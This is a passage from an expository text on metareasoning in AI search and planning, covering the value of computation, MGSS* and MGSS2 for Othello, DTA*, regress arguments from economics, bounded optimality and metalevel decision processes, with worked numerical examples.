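The formula makes two simplifications, which Liu separates. Under the meta-greedy simplification, the program compares only single steps and ignores longer sequences. Under the single-step assumption, the program values each step as if it will act immediately afterwards. Hansen and Zilberstein's myopic stopping rule applies the single-step assumption to running an algorithm for a little longer.

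Valuing each test as if it were the last can lead a program into error. In a small example, the best action is again worth 10 and a rival 8. The program can run two tests on the rival. Each test reduces utility by 0.1 and moves the rival's estimate up or down by 1.5 with equal probability. One test leaves the rival at 9.5 or 6.5. Neither figure is above 10, so the test has no benefit on its own and a net value of −0.1. A program that values tests this way therefore runs neither of them.

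Running both tests would take the rival to 11 one time in four. The expected benefit is 0.25, and subtracting 0.1 for each test leaves a net value of 0.05. The program can do better by running the second test only if the first succeeds. It then runs the second test half the time, so the expected deduction falls to 0.15 and the net value rises to 0.10.

The first test is useful because it can make the second one worth running. With the rival at 9.5, the second test has an even chance of gaining 1, so its expected benefit is 0.5. The program would run the second test under the single-step assumption too, but it never runs the first.

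Russell and Wefald showed in the 1989 paper that the assumption does not hold in general. Hay and colleagues later proved that whenever the single-step rule recommends some computation over acting at once, the optimal policy also computes. The rule can therefore stop too early, but never too late. They explain that it can stop too early because changing one's mind about what to do often takes more than one computation. They also prove that stopping is safe if the rule would stop both in the present state and in every state that further computation could lead to, which is much the same condition as Hansen and Zilberstein's. The two-test example fails this condition because the rule would continue at 9.5.

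Stopping too early can lead to a bad decision. Callaway and colleagues describe an emergency manager deciding which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives, using slow simulations of the damage. Failing to evacuate a city that the tornado then hits is a very serious mistake. One reassuring simulation may not justify leaving people in place, but two or three might. A manager who values each simulation on its own could therefore order an unnecessary evacuation without running any.

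The single-step assumption is attractive because it keeps the metalevel's own work small. If a program has 20 possible steps at every stage, the metalevel values only those 20 steps, rather than 400 sequences of two or 8,000 of three. Later researchers replaced the assumption by treating the choice of computations as a sequential decision problem.

### When one computation affects several actions

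The formula also holds α fixed while the rival's estimate changes. This relies on an assumption that Russell and Wefald call subtree independence. Under this assumption, each computation concerns a part of the search tree that belongs to one of the currently available actions, so it can change only that action's estimate.

This assumption fails for the bridge that every good route crosses. Suppose the route in use is worth 10, a rival is worth 8, and a better estimate of the delay on the bridge would change the rival's value with a standard deviation of 3. The formula gives a benefit of 0.45, but the true benefit is zero, because the new estimate changes both routes' values by the same amount and the gap between them stays at 2. To calculate the benefit correctly, the planner needs the joint distribution of all the estimates that the computation could change. It must then compare the expected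 value of the best action after the computation with that of the action it would have taken anyway.

The assumption also often fails in games, because different orders of moves can lead to the same position. Evaluating that position may therefore affect the estimated value of more than one available move.

### MGSS*: choosing where to grow a game tree

Othello is a board game for two players. A program usually chooses its move by building a tree of possible continuations, scoring the positions at the ends with an evaluation function, and passing the scores back towards the root. Each earlier position gets the highest score among its successors if the program moves next (a max node), or the lowest if the opponent does (a min node). The standard method, alpha-beta search, looks ahead to a set depth and skips branches that can't affect the result.

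Russell and Wefald's MGSS* searches without a set depth. Each computation expands one leaf by generating and scoring every position one move further on. MGSS* repeatedly expands the leaf whose expansion has the highest net value, and plays its best move once no expansion has a positive net value.

Calculating the integral for every leaf would take too long, so Russell and Wefald proved theorems that let the program rule out most leaves with little computation. They call a node irrelevant if no change in its value could change which move is best. For example, the program's best move might be worth 10, while a rival move allows the opponent three replies, worth 6, 11 and 12 to the program. The opponent would choose the reply worth 6, so the rival move is worth 6.

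Expanding the replies worth 11 and 12 is pointless. As long as the other reply stays at 6, raising their values makes no difference, and lowering them can only make the rival move worse. Expanding the reply worth 6 could help, but even if its value rose without limit, the opponent would choose the reply worth 11 instead. The rival move therefore can't rise above 11, a ceiling Russell and Wefald call the node's δ bound, and a single expansion can gain at most 1. If the middle reply were worth 9 instead of 11, the ceiling would be below 10 and the program could ignore the whole rival move.

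That last exclusion depends on the single-step assumption. With replies worth 6, 9 and 12, expanding the two lower ones might raise both to 12, which would make the rival move worth 12 and the best available. No single expansion can do this, so MGSS* gives both expansions a value of zero. Frank describes this limit using a term from conspiracy search, an earlier method by David McAllester that looked for the parts of a tree most likely to affect the choice of move. MGSS* can't search beyond "conspiracy depth 1", after which several leaves would have to change together.

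Russell and Wefald report that MGSS* soundly beat an alpha-beta program that used the same evaluation function, while expanding significantly fewer nodes. Frank is generous in crediting them with the first principled criterion for ending a search, since Good had stated the principle for chess in 1968, but they did turn it into a program that could play. Frank also lists several faults. The program assumed normally distributed errors, which required messy approximations when it passed the distributions up the tree. It also chose its expansions carefully but then picked its move by ordinary minimax, as if the scores at the leaves were correct.

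### MGSS2: one successor at a time

Expanding a leaf all at once wastes some effort. If the first opponent reply examined ruins a move, alpha-beta saves time by skipping the other replies. When a position has many successors, a small sample may also be enough to estimate its value.

Russell therefore broke the computation into smaller pieces in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013), a paper from about 1990 whose online copy has a later date. The new program, MGSS2, generates and scores one successor at a time, so it needs a value for a node it has only partly examined.

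Russell assumes that the scores of a node's successors are independent draws from a distribution q with cumulative distribution Q. The probability that the lowest of n draws is at most x is

1 − (1 − Q(x))ⁿ

At a min node where the lowest score so far is m, MGSS2 uses the expected final value, which is the expectation of the smaller of m and the lowest remaining score. Suppose scores are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, the lowest so far is 4, and two successors remain. The expected final value is the integral of (1 − x/10)² from 0 to 4, which is about 2.6. Plain minimax would record 4, which is too optimistic because the opponent may still have a better reply. MGSS2 uses these expectations throughout the tree in place of minimum and maximum. They allow for successors not yet generated, but MGSS2 still treats the scores it has already calculated as correct, so Frank's objection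 to the final minimax applies to it too.

The smaller steps allow another test for irrelevance. In the earlier tree, the opponent's reply was worth 6 because the program's best answer to it was worth 6. Another answer can raise the reply's value only if it is worth more than 6. If the program starts examining another answer and finds that the opponent has a response worth 5, that answer can't be worth more than 5, and the program can drop it. Russell calls the value that a node must reach to have any effect its γ bound.

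MGSS2 uses precomputed tables to estimate the benefit of generating more successors of the nodes that remain after these tests. Exact values for deep nodes would need impractically large tables, so Russell approximates the chain of functions between a node and the root by the single function in the chain that filters changes most strongly.

He tested MGSS2 against alpha-beta searches to depths of 2 and 6. Both programs used the same evaluation function, a slightly improved version of the one in BILL, an existing Othello program. The games began from random positions, and the programs took turns playing black.

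| Alpha-beta depth | MGSS2 wins | Alpha-beta wins | MGSS2 nodes | Alpha-beta nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

Alpha-beta searched nearly five times as many nodes as MGSS2 at depth 2 and about 60 times as many at depth 6. The results come from very few games, and Russell calls them preliminary. If the two programs were equally strong, MGSS2 would still score 6–2 or better about one time in seven, so the result at depth 6 doesn't establish that it was stronger. The difference in nodes searched is much less likely to be due to luck.

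Russell also adjusted the cost of time at each depth so that MGSS2 would play at least as well as its opponent. The experiment therefore measured how many nodes MGSS2 needed to match alpha-beta. It didn't test whether the program would stop searching at the right moment under a real game clock, where the rules of the game would determine the cost of time.

Node counts also leave out the work of the metalevel. For every node MGSS2 adds, it updates bounds, looks up distributions and compares possible expansions, while alpha-beta mostly scores positions. MGSS2 saves time only if it spends less than about 60 times as long on each node as alpha-beta does at depth 6, or about five times as long at depth 2. Russell reports no running times. Frank raises the same objection to MGSS*, arguing that playing better for a given number of nodes doesn't mean playing better for a given amount of computing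 time. He adds that its running time grew faster than the size of the tree.

This overhead is a general problem. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* suggests that when the object-level reasoner is already good, perfect metareasoning is likely to do worse than none, because the program without it reaches the same answer with less computation. Some metareasoning can still do better than either perfect metareasoning or none. For Othello, the Chessprogramming wiki lists MGSS and MGSS* as alternatives to alpha-beta, but most of the programs it covers use alpha-beta or one of its variants.

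### DTA*: the same idea without an opponent

Russell and Wefald also applied the theory to finding paths, where there is no opponent and the program wants the lowest cost. A* ranks each node n at the edge of its search by

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g is the cost of the path so far and h estimates the cost of the rest. If h never overestimates, A* finds the cheapest path, but the agent may wait a long time before it can move. Richard Korf's Real-time A* searches ahead to a fixed depth, makes one move and repeats. Decision-theoretic A*, or DTA*, keeps this cycle but decides for itself how far to search before each move. Like other real-time searches, it commits to moves before it has a complete path, and so, as *Anytime Heuristic Search* (2011) notes, it can't find optimal solutions.

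Prasangsit (1999), in *Application to Problem-Solving Search*, another summary from the book, explains how DTA* chooses what to expand. The heuristic gives a lower bound on cost, and with a suitable heuristic this bound never falls as the search gets deeper. Searching below an alternative move therefore can't make that move look better. DTA* changes its choice only if the estimated cost of the current best move rises above that of the second best, so it searches only below the current best move.

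That estimate is the lowest among the leaves below the move. Suppose the best move has an estimated cost of 20, the second best has 23, and the best move has three leaves with estimates under 23. The program will switch moves only if all three estimates rise above 23. If one stays below, the work on the other two is wasted. DTA* therefore starts with the leaf that is least likely to rise far enough, a policy called hardest-first search.

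Suppose one expansion settles each leaf, and the chances of rising above 23 are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Hardest-first search always expands one leaf, expands a second with probability 0.2 and expands the third with probability 0.1, for an average of 1.3 expansions. The opposite order averages 1 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.2. The probability that the program changes its choice is 0.08 in either order.

The hardest leaf is usually the one with the lowest f, because its f has the furthest to rise. When several leaves tie, DTA* expands the one with the lowest h, since estimates of shorter distances have less room for error. Within the current best move, A* would expand leaves in the same order if it broke ties the same way, so the decision-theoretic argument mainly changes when the search stops.

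*Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) explores a similar connection for weighted A*, which ranks nodes by g + wh, where w is the weight on the heuristic h. It examines which assumptions, including a one-step approximation, make that ranking agree with the value of expanding each node.

DTA* has a theoretical weakness because it uses lower bounds on cost, while the value of computation requires expected costs. If a move's lower bound is 20 and further search would raise it to 22 on average, the move's expected cost is already 22. Searching below one of two moves can therefore change which one the program chooses, by raising that move's bound, even if the search reveals nothing surprising.

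### The statistics behind the formula

To use the formula, a program needs to predict how its own estimates will change. MGSS* uses Othello statistics on how a position's score compares with that of its best successor. MGSS2 derives the mean and standard deviation of q from the same data. DTA* needs the probability, at each value of h, that its heuristic is wrong by a given amount. Each program also has a number for how much utility is lost to delay.

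These figures form a performance model that describes the evaluation function as much as the program, so a programmer who installed a better evaluation function would have to collect them again. They also contain no information about the computer that runs the search. Neither the Othello board nor the map in a path-finding problem represents that computer, and the formula works without such a representation.

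Russell doubted that designers of complex systems could usually derive formulas like his. He suggested that a program could instead learn the value of each type of computation by recording how much that type had improved past decisions. He and Wefald had made early attempts at this in 1989. The designer would still need to know which features of a situation predict the improvement.

A planner can easily collect some figures during the search. Burns, Ruml and Do (2013), in *Heuristic Search When Time Matters*, compared DTA* and other methods with their own algorithm, Bugsy, which needs no prior training. Bugsy ranks nodes by estimated path cost plus the estimated time it will need to complete the path. It estimates that time by multiplying the number of steps remaining by the average time per expansion and the average number of expansions between one step along a path and the next, both of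 which it measures as it runs. Burns and colleagues found, though, that an even simpler method tends to do best if the designer can supply a representative set of practice problems. This method tries several weights for weighted A* on those problems and keeps the one with the highest average utility.

Bugsy's measurements can change which path it develops. Suppose the van's planner has a 100-minute route that needs 60 more expansions and a 101-minute route that needs 10. If an expansion takes three seconds, the totals are 103 and 101.5 minutes, so the planner should develop the 101-minute route. If an expansion takes 0.3 seconds, the totals are 100.3 and 101.05 minutes, so it should develop the 100-minute route. A second program that slowed the phone enough could therefore switch the planner from the 100-minute route to the 101-minute one, although the planner would have recorded only a longer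 average time per expansion.

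## Bounded optimality and the regress of reasoning about reasoning, 1988–2003

Choosing what to compute is itself a computation. MGSS2's metalevel, for example, uses time that the program could have spent scoring positions. If a planner should compute only when the result is worth the time, the same rule ought to apply to its metalevel. It would then need a third level to decide how long to run the metalevel, a fourth to decide how long to run the third, and so on without end.

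This regress worried economists because it threatened a model they often use to explain imperfect choices. The model assumes that good choices take effort, and that people use the decision procedure that best balances effort and results. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, objects that if people can't find the best action because finding it takes too much effort, it is unclear why they should be able to find the best procedure. The philosopher Holly Smith published "Deciding How to Decide: Is There a Regress Problem?" the same year. Lin (2014) observes that people do stop at some finite level in daily life, and that the difficulty is to explain why stopping there is rational.

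### When a regress does harm

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used a regress of this kind in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) against the view that an act is intelligent only if intelligent planning comes before it. Planning can also be clever or stupid, so intelligent planning would itself need earlier intelligent planning, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that the view was absurd.

Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, replies that an infinite regress doesn't refute a theory by itself. Game theorists often assume that the rules of a game are common knowledge, which means that every player knows them, knows that every player knows them, and so on forever. Nobody has to work through this series, because common knowledge has an equivalent definition that doesn't mention it. For decisions, Mongin calls a regress harmless if, beyond some level, every further level recommends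 the same thing, and vicious otherwise.

Mongin adapts a model from *Infinite Regressions in the Optimizing Theory of Decision* (Mongin and Walliser 1988) to show that optimization can lead to a vicious regress. A firm has to decide how much labour to use at each possible wage, and it pays programmers to work this out. At level one, the firm looks for the most profitable rule and ignores the programmers' pay. Level two includes the cost of programming the level-one rule, level three includes the cost of level two, and no level includes its own cost. He also assumes that rules with more distinct decisions cost more to program.

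Suppose the firm should hire ten workers when the wage is low and six when it is high. A rule that covers both cases takes more computation than "always hire ten", which gives the same result when the wage is low, or "always hire six", which gives the same result when it is high. Level two therefore replaces the two-case rule with a choice between these two simpler rules. But that choice also has two cases, so level three replaces it with something that takes less computation, and the process never ends.

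This is less damaging than it sounds, because the rules can keep changing without changing how many workers the firm hires. If the one-case rules all cost the same, the firm hires ten workers at the low wage and six at the high wage whichever level it consults. Mongin notes that the model depends on the wage affecting the cost of every level. He offers it as an argument that puts the burden of proof on defenders of optimization, not as a theorem against them.

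Mongin describes a routine that ends the regress by optimizing up to some level and from then on always accepting the rule from the level below. The routine may be very inefficient, but it answers the possible defense that every decision method faces the same regress, which would mean the regress is no special objection to optimizing. Most metareasoning programs work roughly like Mongin's routine. MGSS*, for instance, has one metalevel and does not compute whether running it is worth the time.

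### Lipman's fixed point

Lipman asks whether an economist can describe all of a person's options, including every way of thinking harder about them, without having to add another level to the description. In one of his examples, someone chooses between $100 and a bet that pays nothing if a particular 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. They can see the number, so they already have all the information, but they don't know whether it is prime. Lipman therefore treats the answer as uncertain from their point of view, even though only one answer is logically possible.

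They now have more than two options. They could try to test the number on a calculator, or buy a book of algorithms. They may not know how long the test would take, or whether the calculator can handle so many digits. They could reduce this new uncertainty in further ways.

Let D₀ be the set of actions. D₁ adds every procedure for reducing uncertainty about D₀, D₂ adds every procedure for reducing uncertainty about D₁, and so on. The regress ends if this process reaches a fixed point, which is a set that already contains every procedure for reducing uncertainty about its own members.

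The finite levels are not enough in general. A procedure could use a computation from the first level, then one that first appears at the second, then one that first appears at the third, and so on without end. This procedure belongs to no finite level, but it becomes an option once all the finite levels are in place. Lipman therefore continues the sequence with transfinite ordinals, which number the steps that come after an infinite series. He proves that the set of options eventually stops growing, provided there is some limit, possibly infinite, on how many aspects of the uncertainty a single computation can address.

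At that point the model includes every way the person could think further, so Lipman argues that the economist can only assume that the person chooses whatever seems best to them. Only the economist, who is building the model, has to work through the levels.

Lipman and Mongin reach different conclusions partly because they ask different questions. Lipman proves that the list of options stops growing, while Mongin asks whether the recommended rule stops changing as the firm counts the cost of one more level at a time. In Lipman's result, what seems best to the person may still be badly wrong. His proof takes the person's perceptions as given and shows that a suitable list exists without constructing it, so economists can use the result to defend a model, but it doesn't give programmers a way to build a planner.

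Lipman remarks that even at the fixed point, no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself. For example, a planner might have one routine that predicts how long its searches will take and another that predicts how long the first routine will take. However many such routines it has, some uncertainty about its own reasoning will remain.

### Dividing the time between two levels

A smaller question is how to divide limited time between deciding how to solve a problem and solving it. Eric Horvitz and John Breese named this the metareasoning-partition problem in a 1990 report. Time spent on the metalevel can make the remaining time more productive, but it leaves less time for solving the problem.

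For example, suppose the van's planner can examine 20 useful orders of stops per second without any preparation, and that each second it spends choosing where to look raises this rate by 10. If it has T seconds and spends m of them on the metalevel, the number of useful orders it examines is

(T − m)(20 + 10m)

This is highest at m = (T − 2)/2. With ten seconds, the planner should spend four on the metalevel and six on the search, which gives it 360 useful orders instead of 200. With two seconds or less, it should start searching at once.

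Finding m is a third level of reasoning. But the designer can derive the formula once, and the phone then needs only a subtraction and a division. The third level now takes so little computation that there is no point in adding a fourth to decide whether it is worthwhile. However, the designer has to know the two search rates, and most planners are not this simple.

### How hard the metalevel's problem can be

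Conitzer and Sandholm showed in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003) that the metalevel problem can itself be very hard in realistic cases. They analysed three problems that most metareasoning systems would have to solve in some form.

In one of Conitzer and Sandholm's examples, a newspaper company has fleets of delivery trucks in three cities. The orders arrive at midnight, and the company has until five in the morning to improve the three routing plans with an anytime algorithm. It knows exactly how much it would save in each city for any amount of computing time. With five hours, it should spend three on the first city and two on the second, which saves 2.5 units. With six hours, it should spend all six on the third city, which saves 4, so it can't find the six-hour plan by adding an hour to the five-hour plan.

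This problem is NP-complete, even though nothing in it is uncertain. Suppose that each city's algorithm needs a set-up period before it saves anything. The company then has to choose which set-up periods to fit into its limited computing time. This is like choosing which items to fit into a rucksack with a weight limit, a standard NP-complete problem. If returns diminish from the start, the company can solve its problem quickly with the kind of scheduling that Boddy and Dean studied. But Conitzer and Sandholm point out that algorithms often have a set-up period. Others stall and then improve again when they switch to a different kind of search step.

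Another of their examples concerns a robot that can dig at one of three sites. It has a one-in-eight chance of finding gold worth 5 at site A, an even chance of finding silver worth 3 at site B, and an even chance of finding copper worth 2 at site C. Not digging is worth 1. The robot has five units of time for tests. The silver test takes three units, and the gold and copper tests take two each. The silver and copper tests are always right, while the gold test is wrong one time in fifteen.

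The robot should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should then test for gold, because only gold could be worth more. Otherwise it should test for copper. This plan is worth about 2.28, compared with 1.5 for digging at site B without any tests. Starting with copper would be worth 2.25 and starting with gold about 2.23. To find the best first test, the robot has to work out what it would do after each result. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that choosing the first step is NP-hard even if each action allows at most one test with two outcomes, and every outcome is worth −1, 0 or 1. In their example the tests gather information, but the same model applies when each test is a step of computation.

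In the third problem, which is harder still, a robot comes to a gap in the floor that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Descending a staircase is worth 2, jumping a hole is worth 1, and a mistake destroys the robot, so it should walk away unless it is certain. It can check whether it is inside a building, drop something and listen for it to land, or see whether there is a way around the gap. If it has time for only one test, it should check whether it is in a building, because if it is, the gap must be a staircase, and neither of the other tests can identify the gap with certainty on its own. If it has time for two, it should drop something first. That gives an expected utility of 5/12, compared with 1/3 if it starts with the best single test.

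A planner using the single-step assumption would therefore pick the wrong test here. Finding the best policy for problems of this type is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with unlimited time and memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Conitzer and Sandholm consider this their most significant result.

All three results are about the worst case, so they allow for metalevel methods that are usually fast or approximately right. Conitzer and Sandholm say that they are not arguing against metareasoning. The remedies they suggest for future research include "meta-metareasoning algorithms to control the meta-reasoning, etc.", which brings back the regress.

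### From rational actions to rational programs

Russell and Subramanian proposed a different way to avoid the regress in 1995. They compared four things a designer might mean by a rational program, using chess on an ordinary computer as an example.

A perfectly rational agent always acts to maximize its expected utility, given what it has perceived so far. In tournament chess it would always make the best move in time, which no real program can do. A program with calculative rationality eventually returns the move that was best when it started computing, but in chess it would lose on time long before it moved.

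Metalevel rationality is Good's type II rationality, in which the agent finds the best combination of computations and action for each decision. The definition leaves out the work of choosing those computations, which might be more than the work of the search itself. If each move has a time limit, for example, the metalevel has to find the sequence of node expansions that leads to the best move within the limit.

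Russell and Subramanian's own proposal is bounded optimality, which applies to the program as a whole. Let M be the machine, L_M the set of programs that it can run, and E the environment. Running program l on M produces some behaviour, and that behaviour produces a history of events in E. The utility function U scores the history:

V(l, M, E) = U(history of E when M runs l)

If the designer is unsure which environment the program will face, V is the average over the possible environments, weighted by their probabilities. The bounded-optimal program is

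l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), for l in L_M

A bounded optimal program has the highest score among those the machine can run. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold at most 2^67,108,864 different programs. Most of them don't play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected results under tournament conditions.

Optimizing over programs ends the regress because V already includes the time spent at every level. In Mongin's firm, each level leaves out its own cost, so there is always a reason to add another. But if a program's metalevel takes half a second, the program acts half a second later and its score falls accordingly. A program with three levels is scored on the same scale as a program with none, and a further level is worth having only if it raises the score.

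The score leaves out the work of finding l_opt, which now falls on the designer. The designer must specify the machine, the utility function and the probabilities of the different environments, and then search a huge set of programs. A designer who wanted to search optimally would face the same regress. In practice, the designer can think for weeks, while the program must decide within seconds, and one design can serve for many decisions. For a machine that sorts six letters a minute all year, an hour of design time comes to about a thousandth of a second per letter.

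### Three rules and an unknown deadline

Russell and Subramanian could construct bounded-optimal programs only for simple machines. In their main case, the machine has a stock of decision rules, and a program is a list of rules to run in order. Each rule takes a fixed time and recommends an action of known expected quality. At the deadline, the machine acts on the best recommendation it has.

If the designer knows the deadline, the best program is the single rule with the highest quality among those that finish in time. If each second of running time instead reduces the program's value by c, the best program is again a single rule, the one with the highest quality minus c times its running time. Lists of several rules become useful when the deadline is unpredictable but the program receives a signal when the deadline arrives.

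Their example has three rules. Rule r₁ has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, r₂ has quality 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and r₃ has quality 0.7 and takes 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the first ten seconds.

Consider the program r₁r₂r₃. It finishes r₁ after 2 seconds and r₂ after 7. It would finish r₃ after 14, which is always too late. A deadline in the first two seconds finds no recommendation ready, so the program scores nothing. With probability 0.5 the deadline comes between 2 and 7 seconds, when the best recommendation has quality 0.2. With probability 0.3 it comes after 7 seconds, when the best has quality 0.5. The value is therefore

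V = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25

The same calculation gives the value of every other program worth considering:

| Program | Rules finish at (seconds) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 2 | 0.16 |
| r₂ | 5 | 0.25 |
| r₃ | 7 | 0.21 |
| r₁r₂ | 2, 7 | 0.25 |
| r₁r₃ | 2, 9 | 0.21 |
| r₂r₃ | 5, 12 | 0.25 |
| r₁r₂r₃ | 2, 7, 14 | 0.25 |

Russell and Subramanian give r₁r₂ as a bounded-optimal program, but r₂ alone does just as well. Running r₁ first delays r₂ by two seconds, and the loss from this delay exactly equals the gain from having a rough answer early. If r₁ took one second, r₁r₂ would be worth 0.30 and would beat any rule run alone.

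With more rules, the designer needs a faster method than listing every program. Russell and Subramanian prove that there is always an optimal program that runs its rules in increasing order of quality, which leaves 2ⁿ programs to consider for n rules. Each rule adds to the program's expected value its improvement over the previous rule, multiplied by the probability that the deadline comes after it finishes. In r₁r₂, the first rule adds 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and the second adds 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which again makes 0.25. The designer can therefore use dynamic programming to build the best list one rule at a time, keeping only the best value for each last rule and finishing time. For 40 rules with running times of 1 to 40 seconds, this takes on the order of a million steps, while there are about a trillion lists in increasing order of quality.

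### The mail sorter

To see how much a good list could help, Russell and Subramanian simulated a machine that reads the postal codes on letters and sends each letter to a bin. Letters arrive at unpredictable times, and the machine jams if it hasn't dealt with one before the next arrives. It scores 1 for a correct bin and 0 for a wrong one. It can also send a letter to a reject bin, which takes no computing time.

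The rules were 40 neural networks with running times of 1 to 40 seconds. Russell and Subramanian assumed that a network running for t seconds reads the code correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t). A one-second network is then right about 59 per cent of the time and a six-second network more than 99 per cent. The machine can run a short network first to have a reasonable guess in case the next letter comes early.

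The best list and the best single network both scored highest at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the list scored about 7 per cent more than the single network on the same hardware. The list also held up better as arrival times became more variable, because it didn't commit the machine to one running time. The experiment supports the idea that a machine in an unpredictable environment should have several responses of increasing sophistication. The 7 per cent figure depends on the assumed accuracy curve and on arrival statistics that the designer knew in advance.

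A designer often doesn't know the quality of the rules, and may have to learn both the rules and their quality from examples. Russell and Subramanian show that if every learned rule is within 0.02 of the best possible rule with its running time, and every quality estimate is within 0.01 of the truth, the program falls short of the optimum by at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04, however many rules it contains.

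### Optimal up to a faster machine

The strict definition is demanding. If someone rewrites one instruction so that a chess program runs slightly faster, the old version may no longer be bounded-optimal. Computer scientists avoid this problem when they compare ordinary algorithms by ignoring constant factors in running time. Russell and Subramanian's asymptotic bounded optimality allows similar slack. A program l has this property if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every level of complexity n above n₀,

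V*(l, kM, n, E) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, E)

Here kM is a machine k times as fast as M, or one with k times the memory, and V* is the program's worst score in environments of complexity n. The program may do worse than its rivals on the same machine, but increasing its speed or memory by a fixed factor would make up for it.

Russell and Subramanian speed up the machine instead of giving the program more time because the environment keeps changing while the program runs. A mail sorter that takes four times as long to process a letter misses the next one, but a machine four times as fast would let the same program keep up. The definition sets no upper limit on the speedup factor k, so a program that needed a machine a billion times as fast could still satisfy it. Russell and Subramanian accept that the property would mean little if k were enormous.

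The slack allows one program to work under many kinds of time pressure. Russell and Subramanian build it from programs designed for deadlines of increasing length, using the doubling schedule that Russell and Zilberstein had devised for contract algorithms. If a signal marks the deadline, the program stops then. If there is no signal and the value of a result falls steadily with time, the designer has to set a level of quality at which the program should stop, which Russell and Subramanian call an aspiration level. This is Simon's satisficing rule, with the designer calculating the level beforehand.

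### An optimal program that doesn't reason about itself

Bounded optimality depends only on what a program does, so the best program may contain no metareasoning. The mail sorter's program is a fixed list of networks, with no arrival statistics. It runs the networks in order and acts on the best answer so far when the next letter arrives. It never estimates the value of running another network, because the designer did that in advance. Protos, by contrast, calculated the expected value of further computation while the patient waited.

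The program does not need a utility function either. Russell and Subramanian treat U as external to the agent and as defining the problem the designer has to solve. They say that some designs may represent it explicitly, but that "this is by no means required". Someone who watched the sorter might infer that it valued accuracy and knew how often letters arrive, but neither is written in its program.

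Metareasoning can still be part of the best program if it improves the score. Suppose letters arrive quickly in the morning and slowly in the afternoon. A program that measures recent gaps between letters and uses them to choose its list might beat any fixed list, if measuring them doesn't take too long. That program would need a small performance model. Russell and Subramanian also consider agents that learn as they work. They expect that an agent without enough memory for a single stable program would have to rewrite itself as its current program became obsolete.

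Their definitions hold the machine M fixed, and the agent's actions change only the environment. A designer could still represent a power cut as a state of the environment in which the sorter's actions have no effect. The best program for that environment might include a rule that switches to a backup battery when a warning light comes on. This rule would help keep the sorter running, but it could be as simple as the rule for rejecting a letter, and the program could follow it without representing the sorter.

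## Choosing computations as a sequential decision problem, 2011–2026

A designer who expects a bounded-optimal program to include a metalevel has to state exactly what problem the metalevel should solve. Nicholas Hay and Stuart Russell worked on this in a 2011 technical report, and in 2012 Hay and colleagues gave a general definition that treats the choice of computations as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a series of choices with partly random results. An MDP has a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads to each possible next state, and a reward for each step. Solving it means finding the policy (a rule that assigns an action to every state) with the highest expected total reward.

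### Beliefs as states, computations as actions

In a metalevel decision process, each state b is a possible set of beliefs, which in practice means a record of what the planner's computations have returned so far. The actions are the available computations and one extra action, stopping. Running a computation C earns a reward of −c and leads to new beliefs b′ with probability T(b, C, b′). Stopping earns the expected utility of whichever real action then looks best. If μᵢ(b) is the expected utility of action i under beliefs b, the value of being in state b is

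V(b) = max { maxᵢ μᵢ(b), max_C [ −c + Σ T(b, C, b′) · V(b′) ] }

The first term is the value of stopping, and the second is the value of running the best computation and choosing well from then on. The single-step rule uses the same formula but replaces V(b′) with the value of stopping at b′, so it leaves out the value of any computation after the next one.

For example, suppose a van driver has to reach a shop before it closes and can drive through town or take the ring road. The route through town succeeds with probability 1/2. The planner has no information about the ring road, so it treats every probability of success from 0 to 1 as equally likely, but it can simulate that drive with random traffic. After s simulated successes and f failures, it estimates the ring road's probability of success as (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), so the belief state is the pair (s, f).

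Arriving in time is worth 1, and each simulation subtracts 0.05. Before any simulation, both routes are worth 0.5. One success raises the ring road's value to 2/3, and one failure lowers it to 1/3, in which case the planner picks the town. Running one simulation is therefore worth (2/3 + 1/2)/2 − 0.05, or about 0.53, compared with 0.5 for acting at once. The planner should then stop, because one more result could at most make the two routes equal, and the penalties for a longer run of simulations would exceed the gain.

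### How long thinking can last

Hay and colleagues consider a choice between a known option of value λ and an unknown one, with a penalty c for each simulation. They prove that the best policy never runs more than λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 simulations. When λ is 0.5, the limit is 2 for a penalty of 0.05 and 22 for a penalty of 0.01. Because the number of simulations is limited, a computer can find the best policy exactly by working backwards from the last possible simulation, in time that grows as 1/c².

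A weaker result holds for every metalevel decision process. The expected number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by c, the penalty for each computation. If perfect information would raise expected utility by 0.2 and c is 0.01, the best policy runs at most 20 computations on average. A policy that averaged more would do worse than acting at once.

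This limits only the average. In another of their examples, one route succeeds half the time, and a second is either good, succeeding two times in three, or bad, succeeding one time in three. Each simulated success doubles the odds that the second route is good, and each failure halves them. With a penalty of 0.005, the planner should keep simulating until one possibility is four times as likely as the other. If the odds start even, they are even again after two simulations four times in nine. (The paper gives one time in three, but the posterior odds imply 4/9.) The planner needs 3.6 simulations on average, but in about 2 per cent of cases the odds are still even after ten, and no number of simulations guarantees that it will have stopped.

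The planner's total penalty for running simulations can even exceed the value of the decision. The planner cannot recover earlier penalties, so when it returns to even odds, the next simulation is worth exactly as much as the first was.

### Simulations are not slot machines

Programs for the board game Go made this theory practical to test. Many of them used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of positions by playing out large numbers of partly random games. A popular version called UCT chooses which move to simulate, at each position in the tree, by the highest value of

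average result + k · √(2 ln N / n)

where N counts the simulations through that position, n counts those that tried the move, and k is a constant that the programmer tunes. The second term favours moves the program has rarely tried. UCT borrows this rule from the gambler at the slot machines, whose problem is known as a bandit problem.

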